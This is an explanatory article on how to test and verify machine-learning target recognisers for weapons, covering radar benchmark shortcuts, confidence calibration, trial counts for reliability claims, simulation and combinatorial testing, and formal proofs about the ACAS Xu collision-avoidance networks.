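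A real example comes from MSTAR, an American collection of radar pictures of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark since the 1990s. Networks now identify about 99 per cent of its vehicles. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 picture, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Earlier researchers had found identical ground in the training and test pictures, perhaps because the vehicles had not moved between flights, but the details of how the pictures were taken are not public.

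This result shows that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that an ordinary network uses it, because a network that sees only the frame has nothing else to learn from. An older experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, gives more direct evidence. When they removed the surroundings from the test pictures, the accuracy of a network trained on whole pictures fell from 98 to 33 per cent. Some of that fall may have happened because blank surroundings were unfamiliar to the network. But *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that in one network, for four of the classes, the part of the picture containing the vehicle counted against the right answer.

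Shaya showed the harm a shortcut can do by training networks on ATRNet-STAR images from sandstone and bare soil, then testing them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network sees | Familiar scenes (% correct) | New scenes (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle and a small area around it | 94.7 | 30.8 |

Hiding most of the background lowered accuracy by two points in the familiar scenes and raised it by eight in the new ones, so the background was causing some of the errors. But it was not the main cause, because the networks still misidentified more than two-thirds of the vehicles with most of it hidden. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings can leave a vehicle in radar shadow and that echoes from nearby trees can overlap with the vehicle's, so the vehicle itself looks different in a cluttered scene.

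Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar pictures. This extra training did not appear to make the network rely more on the vehicles. With the vehicles removed, it scored 79.2 per cent, compared with 73.3 for ConvNeXt. Both networks scored 99.1 per cent on whole MSTAR pictures, so the benchmark score did not reveal this difference.

Shaya's paper is a preprint by a single author, but its MSTAR result agrees with two decades of earlier work. Testing had already revealed the problem with the benchmark's background, and researchers first published warnings about it in 2004 and 2005. More than half of studies on recognising targets in SAR images still rely on MSTAR, according to Liu and colleagues.

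### Confidence that stays high when the answer is wrong

An operator might accept a recogniser that is often wrong if it gave a warning when its confidence was low. That requires calibration, which means that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80 per cent of the labels a calibrated network assigns with 80 per cent confidence are right.

A hypothetical network reports either 95 or 70 per cent confidence and is tested on 1,000 pictures from a familiar angle and 1,000 from a new one. The numbers below are invented, but the totals for the new angle match Simpson's figures if his 90 per cent was an average.

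| Reported confidence | Familiar angle: pictures | Familiar angle: correct | New angle: pictures | New angle: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 800 | 200 |
| 70% | 400 | 280 | 200 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 1,000 | 250 |

At the familiar angle the network is perfectly calibrated, since 570 is 95 per cent of 600 and 280 is 70 per cent of 400. At the new angle, its average confidence rises from 85 to 90 per cent while its accuracy falls to 25. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of pictures:

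$$0.8 \times |0.25 - 0.95| + 0.2 \times |0.25 - 0.70| = 0.65.$$

The same calculation gives zero for the familiar angle.

Suppose commanders allow attacks only when confidence is above 90 per cent. At the familiar angle, the weapon would attack 600 times and be wrong 30 times. At the new angle, it would attack 800 times and be wrong 600 times, so the rule meant to restrain the weapon would allow more attacks where the weapon is less reliable.

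Confidence can behave like this because training rewards a network for scoring the correct label much higher than the others on the training pictures. Nothing in training forces the scores closer together on a picture unlike those. Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant. With the tank's scores of 5, 2 and 1, dividing by two lowers the confidence from 94 to 74 per cent without changing the answer. But they have to choose the constant using pictures they already have. If they used pictures from the familiar angle for the imaginary network, they would conclude that it needed no correction.

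Testers therefore need to measure calibration separately in each condition. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) describes how to do this with road cameras, by training networks only on clear daytime scenes and then calculating their expected calibration error in bad weather.

Uneven training data can make wrong answers more dangerous even when nobody reports a confidence score. Shaya trained networks on pictures of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of another ten types at 15° only. At 60°, the networks correctly identified the 30 types 68.6 per cent of the time, which might look good enough to use. They correctly identified the other ten only 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had any training pictures at 60°. They labelled 89.5 per cent of the pictures of those ten types as one of the 30, whereas random guessing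 would have done so 75 per cent of the time. Apparently the networks had learned that a picture from 60° must show one of the vehicles they had seen from that angle in training.

An army could easily create this imbalance by collecting overhead pictures of every enemy vehicle it could find but none of tractors. Its recogniser would then tend to mistake a tractor seen from overhead for an enemy vehicle. Shaya calls such mistakes confident, but he published no confidence scores, so his experiment shows only that the networks named the wrong vehicle.

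### Testing on new places and damaged pictures

Developers usually test a recogniser on a random selection of their pictures. If a drone circled a vehicle while filming it, neighbouring frames are almost identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. The network then passes by recognising pictures it has practically seen before. Testers can prevent this by holding back every picture from a particular place, flight or sensor. In Baur and colleagues' study of drone pictures of landmines, accuracy was 99.3 per cent on a partly separate test set and 71.5 per cent on a completely separate one.

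In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detectors on pictures from Italy to find two types of landmine lying on the ground, then tested them in Italy and the United States. A detector has to find the object as well as name it, so they used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed mines and false alarms. All 35 detectors did worse in the United States, but by very different amounts.

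| Detector | Score in Italy | Score in the US | Mines found in Italy | Mines found in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 85% | 40% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 81% | 68% |

YOLOv12-Small had the highest score in Italy, so a buyer who saw only the Italian results would probably have chosen it. In the United States, using the confidence threshold that had worked best in Italy, it missed three mines in five, and false alarms rose from 8 to 54 per cent of its detections. RF-DETR-Large processes 22 pictures a second, compared with 401 for YOLOv12-Small, which might rule it out for some aircraft. The American pictures also differed in slope, viewpoint, distance and the colour of the mines, and the researchers used replicas, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of location.

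The experiment also showed that errors in the test can cause part of a bad result. In the original version of the collection, the labels for the two mine types were swapped in the American pictures. Five detectors trained on that version scored an average of 0.101 on those pictures. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels and rescored the same answers, the average rose to 0.350. The labeling error had caused much of the apparent drop in performance, but a large drop remained.

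Testers who cannot photograph targets in bad weather can add the weather to their pictures. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test CLIP, a family of networks that learn from internet pictures and their captions and can often name objects without special training. The researchers, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, collected about 50 pictures of each of 18 military vehicles. They covered between 0 and 100 per cent of each test picture, in steps of 5 per cent, with grey snow, rain, bars or other patterns.

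The shape of the covering mattered as much as the amount. With about 80 per cent of the picture hidden, one network's accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points behind vertical bars and by 60.2 points in rain. A test that recorded only how much of the vehicle was hidden would not have shown this difference.

Special training produced a less obvious result. When the researchers retrained only the final layer of one network on the 18 vehicles, its accuracy on clean pictures rose from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. Its robustness to snow fell from 54.0 to 36.0 per cent. Robustness here means the average accuracy over all levels of snow, divided by the accuracy without snow. Multiplying back gives the average accuracy itself:

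$$0.556 \times 0.540 \approx 30.0\%, \qquad 0.880 \times 0.360 \approx 31.7\%.$$

Averaged over the snow levels, the retrained network was about as good as before, and nearly all of its 32-point improvement on clean pictures disappeared. Someone who tested it only in clear conditions would have expected a much better weapon. The evidence is limited because there were only about 30 test pictures of each vehicle, the researchers ran each test once, and grey dots are a crude imitation of snow. Real snow also covers the ground, changes the light and sits on the vehicle.

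None of these tests helps much if the results are then averaged together. Take ConvNeXt's scores of 96.0 per cent on familiar radar pictures and 21.3 per cent at 60°. If 90 per cent of the test pictures are familiar and 10 per cent are from 60°, the overall score is

$$0.9 \times 96.0 + 0.1 \times 21.3 \approx 88.5\%.$$

A respectable overall score is useless to a commander whose aircraft will look down at 60° if the network performs poorly at that angle. Separate results for each angle, place, sensor and type of weather would expose the weakness, but each needs enough trials of its own. The proportion of friendly, civilian and enemy objects also matters, as it did for the Patriots in Iraq.

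Shaya recommends reporting control tests with every published score, including one with the target removed and one with only the target visible. These require only two extra training runs for each setting. A high score with the target removed suggests that a network can do well on the benchmark without recognizing the target, whatever its overall accuracy. The Department of Defense wants testers involved from the start of development and recommends mathematical proofs as a supplement to physical tests.

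### Detecting unfamiliar input

Since testers cannot try every condition, developers would like the recogniser to detect pictures unlike its training data and pass them to a person. The simplest detector rejects any picture that the network classifies with low confidence. In the calibration example, rejecting everything below 80 per cent would remove 400 of the 1,000 familiar pictures and only 200 of the 1,000 from the new angle, so the detector would give more warnings when the network was working properly than when it was failing.

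A more elaborate method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same picture through the network many times with different parts switched off at random. If the answers vary a lot, the system flags the picture as uncertain. In an earlier study, Lekhak and colleagues used this method to flag unreliable identifications of explosive ordnance when the pictures were noisy, ambiguous or deliberately misleading. But that study used simulated data in controlled conditions, and they consider the method's performance under real changes of environment unresolved. The method could also miss an error if all the versions of the network relied on the same misleading background and so gave the same wrong answer.

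The evidence that such detectors work on military targets is therefore weak. Before relying on one, a commander would need to know how many unfamiliar pictures it catches and how many familiar ones it wrongly flags, under the changes the weapon is likely to meet. Both numbers matter because a detector that flags every picture catches all the unfamiliar ones but gives the operator no reason to take any one warning seriously.

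Shaya suggests a rule that does not depend on the network's output. Aircraft normally record the angle at which they take a picture, so a simple program can compare it with the angles in the training data for each type of vehicle and send the picture to an analyst if the gap is too large. This check would probably have stopped the Air Force's program, which was trained on oblique pictures, from identifying missiles in pictures taken from overhead. The limit would have to be strict, because accuracy ranged from 37 to 73 per cent in Shaya's experiments even when the gap was only 15°, and he had no data on smaller gaps. The rule also works only for conditions that people can measure, and there is no equivalent measure of how much a factory yard differs from bare soil.

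## How many trials a claim of safety needs

Suppose a company offers an army a loitering munition that hunts for missile launchers, and claims that fewer than one in 1,000 of its decisions about a vehicle leads to a wrong engagement. The army puts launchers, lorries and tractors on a range and flies the weapon over them with a dummy warhead. Each decision to attack or not counts as one trial. After 100 trials the weapon has made no mistakes. This is weak evidence for the claim, because a weapon that was wrong in 1 per cent of its decisions, ten times the claimed limit, would have a 37 per cent chance of the same result ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

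### The zero-failure rule

Let $p$ be the chance of a wrong engagement in one trial. The chance that $n$ trials all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The army wants enough trials that a weapon with $p = 0.001$, which just fails to meet the claim, would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through them without a mistake. That requires

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

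With $p = 0.001$ the fraction comes to 2,994.2, so the army needs 2,995 trials without a failure. For small error rates, the number of trials needed is roughly $3/p$.

| Error rate to rule out | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 820 years |

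Software errors can be described with probability even though a program does not wear out and normally produces the same answer from the same input in the same state. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, justified this in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* on the grounds that inputs arrive unpredictably, so errors appear at random.

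The 95 per cent means that a weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would fail the test at least 95 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that a weapon which passes meets the claim. Weapons that meet the claim often fail the test too. One with an error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the claimed limit, would pass all 2,995 trials only 22 per cent of the time. Even at 1 in 10,000, a weapon would fail about one time in four.

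One in 1,000 is also a fairly loose limit. The Patriots in Iraq made one wrong engagement per 20,500 sorties, and ruling out a rate that high would have taken about 61,400 sorties without a failure.

### What one failure does to the count

Say the weapon attacks a tractor in trial 1,800. The company's claim may still be true, but the army now needs more trials to support it. A weapon with an error rate of $p$ can get through a test that allows one failure by making no mistakes or exactly one, so the condition becomes

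$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05.$$

For 1 in 1,000, the smallest $n$ is 4,742. The mistake adds 1,747 trials to the number the army needs, and a second mistake would raise the total to about 6,300.

Before testing starts, the army has to decide how many failures to allow. If it plans for 2,995 trials and extends the test to 4,742 only when it sees a failure, a weapon whose failure rate is right at the limit gets two chances to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent, and further extensions would raise it more.

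These sums also hold only if nobody repairs the weapon after it attacks the tractor. If engineers change the program, the earlier trials were of a different program, so strictly the count goes back to zero, even if the repair is small. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only apparent way to become confident that a repair hasn't done so is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

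### Whether the trials count

The formula treats the trials as independent. Suppose the army gets 3,000 trials from 30 flights, each of which passes the same parked lorry 100 times in the same light. If the weapon recognises the lorry on the first pass, it will probably do so on the other 99, so the army may have only about 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without an error rule out only error rates above $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5 per cent, which is 95 times the claimed limit.

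The trials must also cover the conditions of real use, in the right proportions. Suppose the weapon is never wrong in open country but is wrong 5 per cent of the time in woodland, and a tenth of its wartime decisions will concern vehicles in woodland. Trials on an open range would find no errors, however many were run, but the weapon's error rate in the war would be $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5$ per cent, five times the limit.

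Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. They did know of industrial projects in which testers had reproduced real use well enough for their predictions to hold up later. Those testers could presumably study how people used the product or its predecessors, but the army would have to guess how much of a future war will be fought in woodland. The enemy may also move his launchers into the woods once he learns that the weapon performs badly there.

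### Where live testing runs out

Butler and Finelli considered much stricter requirements than 1 in 1,000. Their main example is a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a computer that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

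Engineers had hoped to do better with reliability growth models. To use one, they test a program until it fails, repair it, test it again, and extrapolate from the improvement so far. In one experiment, five repairs cut the chance of failure per input from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight computer's requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

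Common faults show up early in testing, and rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system under test, the total running time increased nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

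A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can still be tested. Ten months of flying is expensive, but armies pay for longer programmes. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had only shown how much evidence each claim needs and left readers to judge whether they could obtain it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Ashmore worries that where it is possible, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A company that can count its weapon's errors should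 therefore do so even if the weapon is certified. For a claim of 1 in a million, though, the army needs evidence besides range trials.

### Evidence from before the trials

The army knows something about the weapon before the first flight, such as who built it and how earlier versions performed. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, a method that starts from a belief and revises it as results come in, to count this knowledge. In the simplest version of their formula, after $n$ clean trials the chance that the next $m$ will also be clean is

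$$\frac{b+n}{b+n+m}.$$

Here $b$ expresses the initial belief as a number of clean trials the army has, in effect, already watched. An observer who starts with no useful belief sets $b = 0$. After 2,995 clean trials, he gives a 75 per cent chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean, but only an even chance that the next 2,995 will be.

If the record of an earlier version counts as 2,000 trials, the army needs only about 1,000 more to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. It is hard to decide how many trials the record should count as, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A good development method is weaker evidence than one might expect. If a company's method has succeeded all five times it was used, and the army knows nothing else about the method, the expected chance of success on the sixth use is $(5+1)/(5+2)$, or 86 per cent.

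For a rate of 1 in a million, the initial belief would have to be equivalent to more than 2.99 million trials, and the 2,995 flights would add almost nothing, so the army would have to believe the company before testing the weapon. Expert judgement often fills this gap, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to remain important because claims about safety are rarely certain (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). The expert's doubt can matter more than the rate he names. If he is 90 per cent sure that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000 and can say nothing about the other 10 per cent, the most pessimistic reading gives an error rate of $0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 1$, or about 10 per cent.

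The company might instead propose two recognition programs, written by separate teams, and let the weapon attack only when both identify a launcher. It could argue that if each is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, both will be wrong once in a million. That multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs did improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose 1 per cent of vehicles are hard to identify, and each program misidentifies 10 per cent of those and none of the rest. Each program's error rate is still 1 in 1,000. Even if the programs err independently on the hard vehicles, both are wrong in $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$ of all cases, or 1 in 10,000. That is ten times better than one program alone, but 100 times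 worse than the company's figure.

### Simulated trials

Simulation seems to make the required number of trials feasible. If one simulated decision takes ten seconds, 1,000 computers can work through 3 million in a little over eight hours. In 1993 Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could establish even very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. They did not think this would help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They thought the limit was now whether people could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer is right.

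Identifications are easy to score in a simulator, which records whether each vehicle is a launcher or a tractor. But 3 million simulated trials without an error rule out an error rate of 1 in a million only in the simulated world. Suppose the simulator's makers left out wet camouflage netting, which appears in one real encounter in 500 and makes the weapon attack the wrong vehicle half the time. The real error rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, however many simulated trials the weapon passes.

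The simulation therefore needs its own validation. Engineers can fly the weapon over real vehicles, reproduce each encounter in the simulator, and check whether the weapon makes the same decision in both. Under the zero-failure rule, they need 2,995 live comparisons without a disagreement to be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. The army could instead have used those flights to test the weapon directly.

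Comparing the simulator's measurements with those from real flights takes fewer flights than comparing decisions. A few dozen flights might show that the simulated weapon detects launchers from 20 per cent too far away, well before this error changed any decision. Differences between simulated and measured radar pictures may also affect trained models. But the comparison is evidence that the simulator is accurate only in conditions like those of the flights, and an army often cannot stage the situations it would most like to simulate, such as an enemy column mixed with refugees.

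Porter and colleagues accept that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They recommend treating these systems like medical residents, by letting them do the least risky part of the job under supervision and recording what they would have done with more freedom. The army could use the munition as an unarmed scout for a year and have it log every vehicle it would have attacked, which would provide perhaps thousands of trials in actual service. Someone would still have to identify each vehicle, and a year of peacetime patrols might include little that resembles a battle.

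### Covering combinations of conditions

These calculations concern how often the weapon fails. Testers can also choose trials deliberately to find particular faults. Suppose they list ten conditions that might matter, including viewing angle, distance, weather, ground and type of vehicle, and give each four values. There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, too many to test in flight.

Combinatorial testing relies on the fact that most software failures depend on only a few conditions at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that in one NASA database system, 67 per cent of failures each needed only one value to trigger them, and 93 per cent needed no more than two. If one or two values are enough to cause most failures, testers can aim to include every pair of values at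 least once, such as fog with a tractor or an overhead view with snow.

One flight sets all ten conditions, so it covers 45 pairs of values. Any two conditions have $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs of values, and a flight can cover only one of them, so a plan that covers every pair needs at least 16 flights. NIST's program produces a plan with 30.

| What the tests cover | Combinations to cover | Tests from NIST's program | Random tests needed |
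|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 720 | 30 | 145 |
| Every set of three | 7,680 | 151 | 914 |
| Every set of four | 53,760 | 657 | 2,256 |

(These are not proven minimums. NIST describes the sizes in its own collection of such plans as upper bounds.)

A plan that covers every pair can easily miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions are present together, such as fog, an overhead view and a tractor with its loader raised. Thirty flights can include at most 30 of the 64 combinations of values for any three conditions, and at most 30 of the 256 for any four. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing pairs may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs or more, and do not consider it sufficient for critical software. In Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's comparison on a simulated computer network, the same number of random tests did better than pairwise tests at finding deadlocks, in which programs wait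 for one another forever. They suggest that the random tests may have included more of the larger combinations.

Testers will miss some faults however many combinations they cover. They may leave a relevant condition off the list, as they might well have left out hours since start-up for the Patriot before the Gulf War. A fault may also lie between the chosen values, if testers fly at 30° and 60° and the weapon fails only near 45°. And a weapon that is wrong in 10 per cent of encounters with a tractor in fog will probably pass if the plan includes that pair only once or twice. These gaps matter more for trained models than for the medical devices, browsers and databases behind NIST's figures. A fault in a rule-based program tends to appear every time its conditions are met, while a network may recognise one tractor and miss a nearly identical one. There is also little evidence that a network's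 mistakes depend on only a few conditions that people can name.

Thirty flights without an error also give little information about the error rate. The testers did not draw them at random from real use, and even if they had, the result would rule out only rates above 9.5 per cent, as with the 30 flights over the lorry.

### Searching for failures

Testers can often do better by using each result to choose the next trial. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, explain why a fixed plan may not be enough. Engineers can test a car tyre on a few well-chosen combinations of road, temperature and water, then infer how it behaves in between, because they know which conditions matter and roughly where its grip changes quickly. Nobody knows this much about an autonomous system, so Tate and Sparrow want tools that direct both simulated and real tests towards conditions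 likely to cause problems. In 2018 several such tools were in development, but none was standard.

For the munition, an adaptive search might begin with 50 simulated encounters spread over all ten conditions. The program records whether the weapon attacks a tractor and how close it comes to doing so, measured by the gap between the weapon's scores for "tractor" and "launcher". If the gap is smallest for tractors seen from overhead at dusk, the next 50 encounters concentrate on similar views. The program repeats this until the weapon attacks a tractor, then varies the conditions slightly to find how far the problem extends.

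The search works well if the gap narrows gradually as conditions approach the failure. If the weapon scores tractors correctly at every angle except one, the search has no trend to follow and may do no better than random trials. Littlewood and Strigini thought that software often fails this way, on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under steadily increasing stress. They therefore saw stress testing mainly as a way to find bugs, not to measure dependability.

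A search for errors concentrates on conditions where the weapon is likely to fail, so 40 wrong attacks in 200 such trials do not imply a 20 per cent error rate in real use. To estimate the real rate, testers have to weight each result by how often its conditions occur in real use. Suppose they run 1,000 random trials of overhead views at dusk, in which the weapon is wrong 100 times, and 1,000 random trials of everything else, in which it is never wrong. The raw error rate is 5 per cent. If overhead views at dusk make up 1 per cent of real encounters, they contribute $0.01 \times 0.1$, or 1 in 1,000, to the real rate. The testers have measured that contribution far better than they could with 2,000 ordinary trials, which would have produced about two errors. If such views make up 5 per cent of encounters, the real rate is at least 1 in 200. Even if they make up only 1 per cent, the total could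 be about 0.4 per cent, four times the company's limit, because the 1,000 clean trials of everything else rule out only rates above 0.3 per cent there.

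## ACAS Xu and the X-62A: proving limits and enforcing them in flight

Trials check only some of the inputs a system could receive. Formal verification mathematically proves that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. Where nobody can prove enough about a complex controller, engineers can add run-time assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor that overrides the controller when it is about to break a safety limit. Researchers developed proofs for neural networks largely on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Run-time assurance has flown on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that trained software agents have also flown in practice dogfights. Neither the ACAS Xu work nor the X-62A flights required the machine to identify the enemy.

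### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu watches for an approaching aircraft, called the intruder, and gives its own aircraft one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. The designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. As an experiment, researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

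The system chooses a network based on its previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. That network takes five numbers (the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores each possible piece of advice. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all of them had ended safely, the zero-failure rule would exclude only collision rates above about 1 in 500,000, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wanted to know what the networks would do at every point between the simulated encounters.

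### Turning "never" into a solvable problem

One of their properties is that the network must never choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching fast. This covers every input in which the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and flying in nearly the opposite direction, with both aircraft moving at more than 950 feet per second.

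Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, searches for an input that violates the property. It expresses the limits on distance, direction, heading and speed as inequalities, along with the opposite of the property, which is that "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any other advice. It then represents the network as a set of equations and looks for values that satisfy all the equations and inequalities at once. Any such values are a counterexample, an actual input on which the network gives the forbidden advice. If the program can show that none exist, the property holds everywhere within those limits.

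Each of the network's 300 internal nodes adds up weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is negative. This last step is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). If we knew which totals were positive, only linear equations and inequalities would remain, which the standard simplex method solves quickly. But each total can be positive or not, so 300 nodes have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations.

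Katz and colleagues explain how they avoid most of them with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input $x$, two nodes and one output:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

Suppose Reluplex must determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every value at zero. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5. The output must equal the sum of what the two nodes pass on, so it raises what the first node passes on to 0.5. That node's own total is still zero, so Reluplex raises the total to 0.5 as well, and then the input $x$ that feeds it. Finally, it sets the second node's total to −0.5, so that node still passes on zero. All the constraints now hold with $x = 0.5$, and Reluplex never had to try the positive and negative cases separately.

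Proving that something is impossible often requires separate cases. One example is proving that no input $x$ between −1 and 1 can produce an output of at least 1.5. Each node passes on something between 0 and 1, so a rough calculation shows only that the output cannot exceed 2. Splitting the problem by the sign of $x$ covers every input in the range with two short calculations. If $x$ is zero or positive, the second node passes on zero and the output is $x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first node passes on zero and the output is $-x$, which is also at most 1.

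Reluplex delays such splits as long as possible, repairing a node up to five times before splitting on it and repeatedly narrowing the range of values each node can take. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex solved each of eight simple test problems in at most 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers finished three of them within a four-hour limit.

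### What the proofs found

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Some applied to nearly all 45 networks and others to only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 109.6 |
| 2. Same intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
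| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
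| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown this kind of disagreement, so the search confirmed a known problem and supplied an exact input for retraining. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable, which meant that the property was wrong.

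### The scale reached by 2026

The finished checks in the table took about ten days of computing. ACAS Xu has since become a standard test in an annual competition for verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The competition had 186 ACAS Xu checks, each limited to 116 seconds. Three of the 13 programs solved all of them, including property 7, which Reluplex could not solve. Many checks took only a few seconds. The hardware had also changed, since most entrants used graphics processors, but a deliberately simple baseline program still solved half the checks.

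The leading programs mostly work by passing upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer and splitting the problem wherever the limits are too loose, as in the second small example. The method works on far larger networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, completed all 18 checks on an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network.

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to check, however. The best program solved only 38 of 60 checks on much smaller image classifiers, a set chosen to include hard cases. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, the programs found 36 counterexamples in 45 checks and proved no properties.

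The range of inputs each check covers also matters. One set of checks concerns a camera that moves slightly while the network identifies an object in a room. The camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and the best programs solved 99 of the 100 checks. In the radar experiments, military-style target recognition lost a third of its accuracy when the viewing angle changed by 15 degrees, about 60,000 times the rotation in the camera checks.

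### What remains open after a proof

How useful a proof is depends on the property it proves. Property 3 covers an intruder at most 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn begun then would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. The network should not report "clear of conflict" there, and it is good to know that it never does, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, the guarantee applies too late to help anyone.

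In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice avoid collisions. They worked backwards from every possible near miss, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and kept only the positions from which the networks' advice would have led to the near miss. They repeated this second by second. If they reached a position where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, a distance at which the system is not yet active, then the networks' advice had led from a safe start to a near miss.

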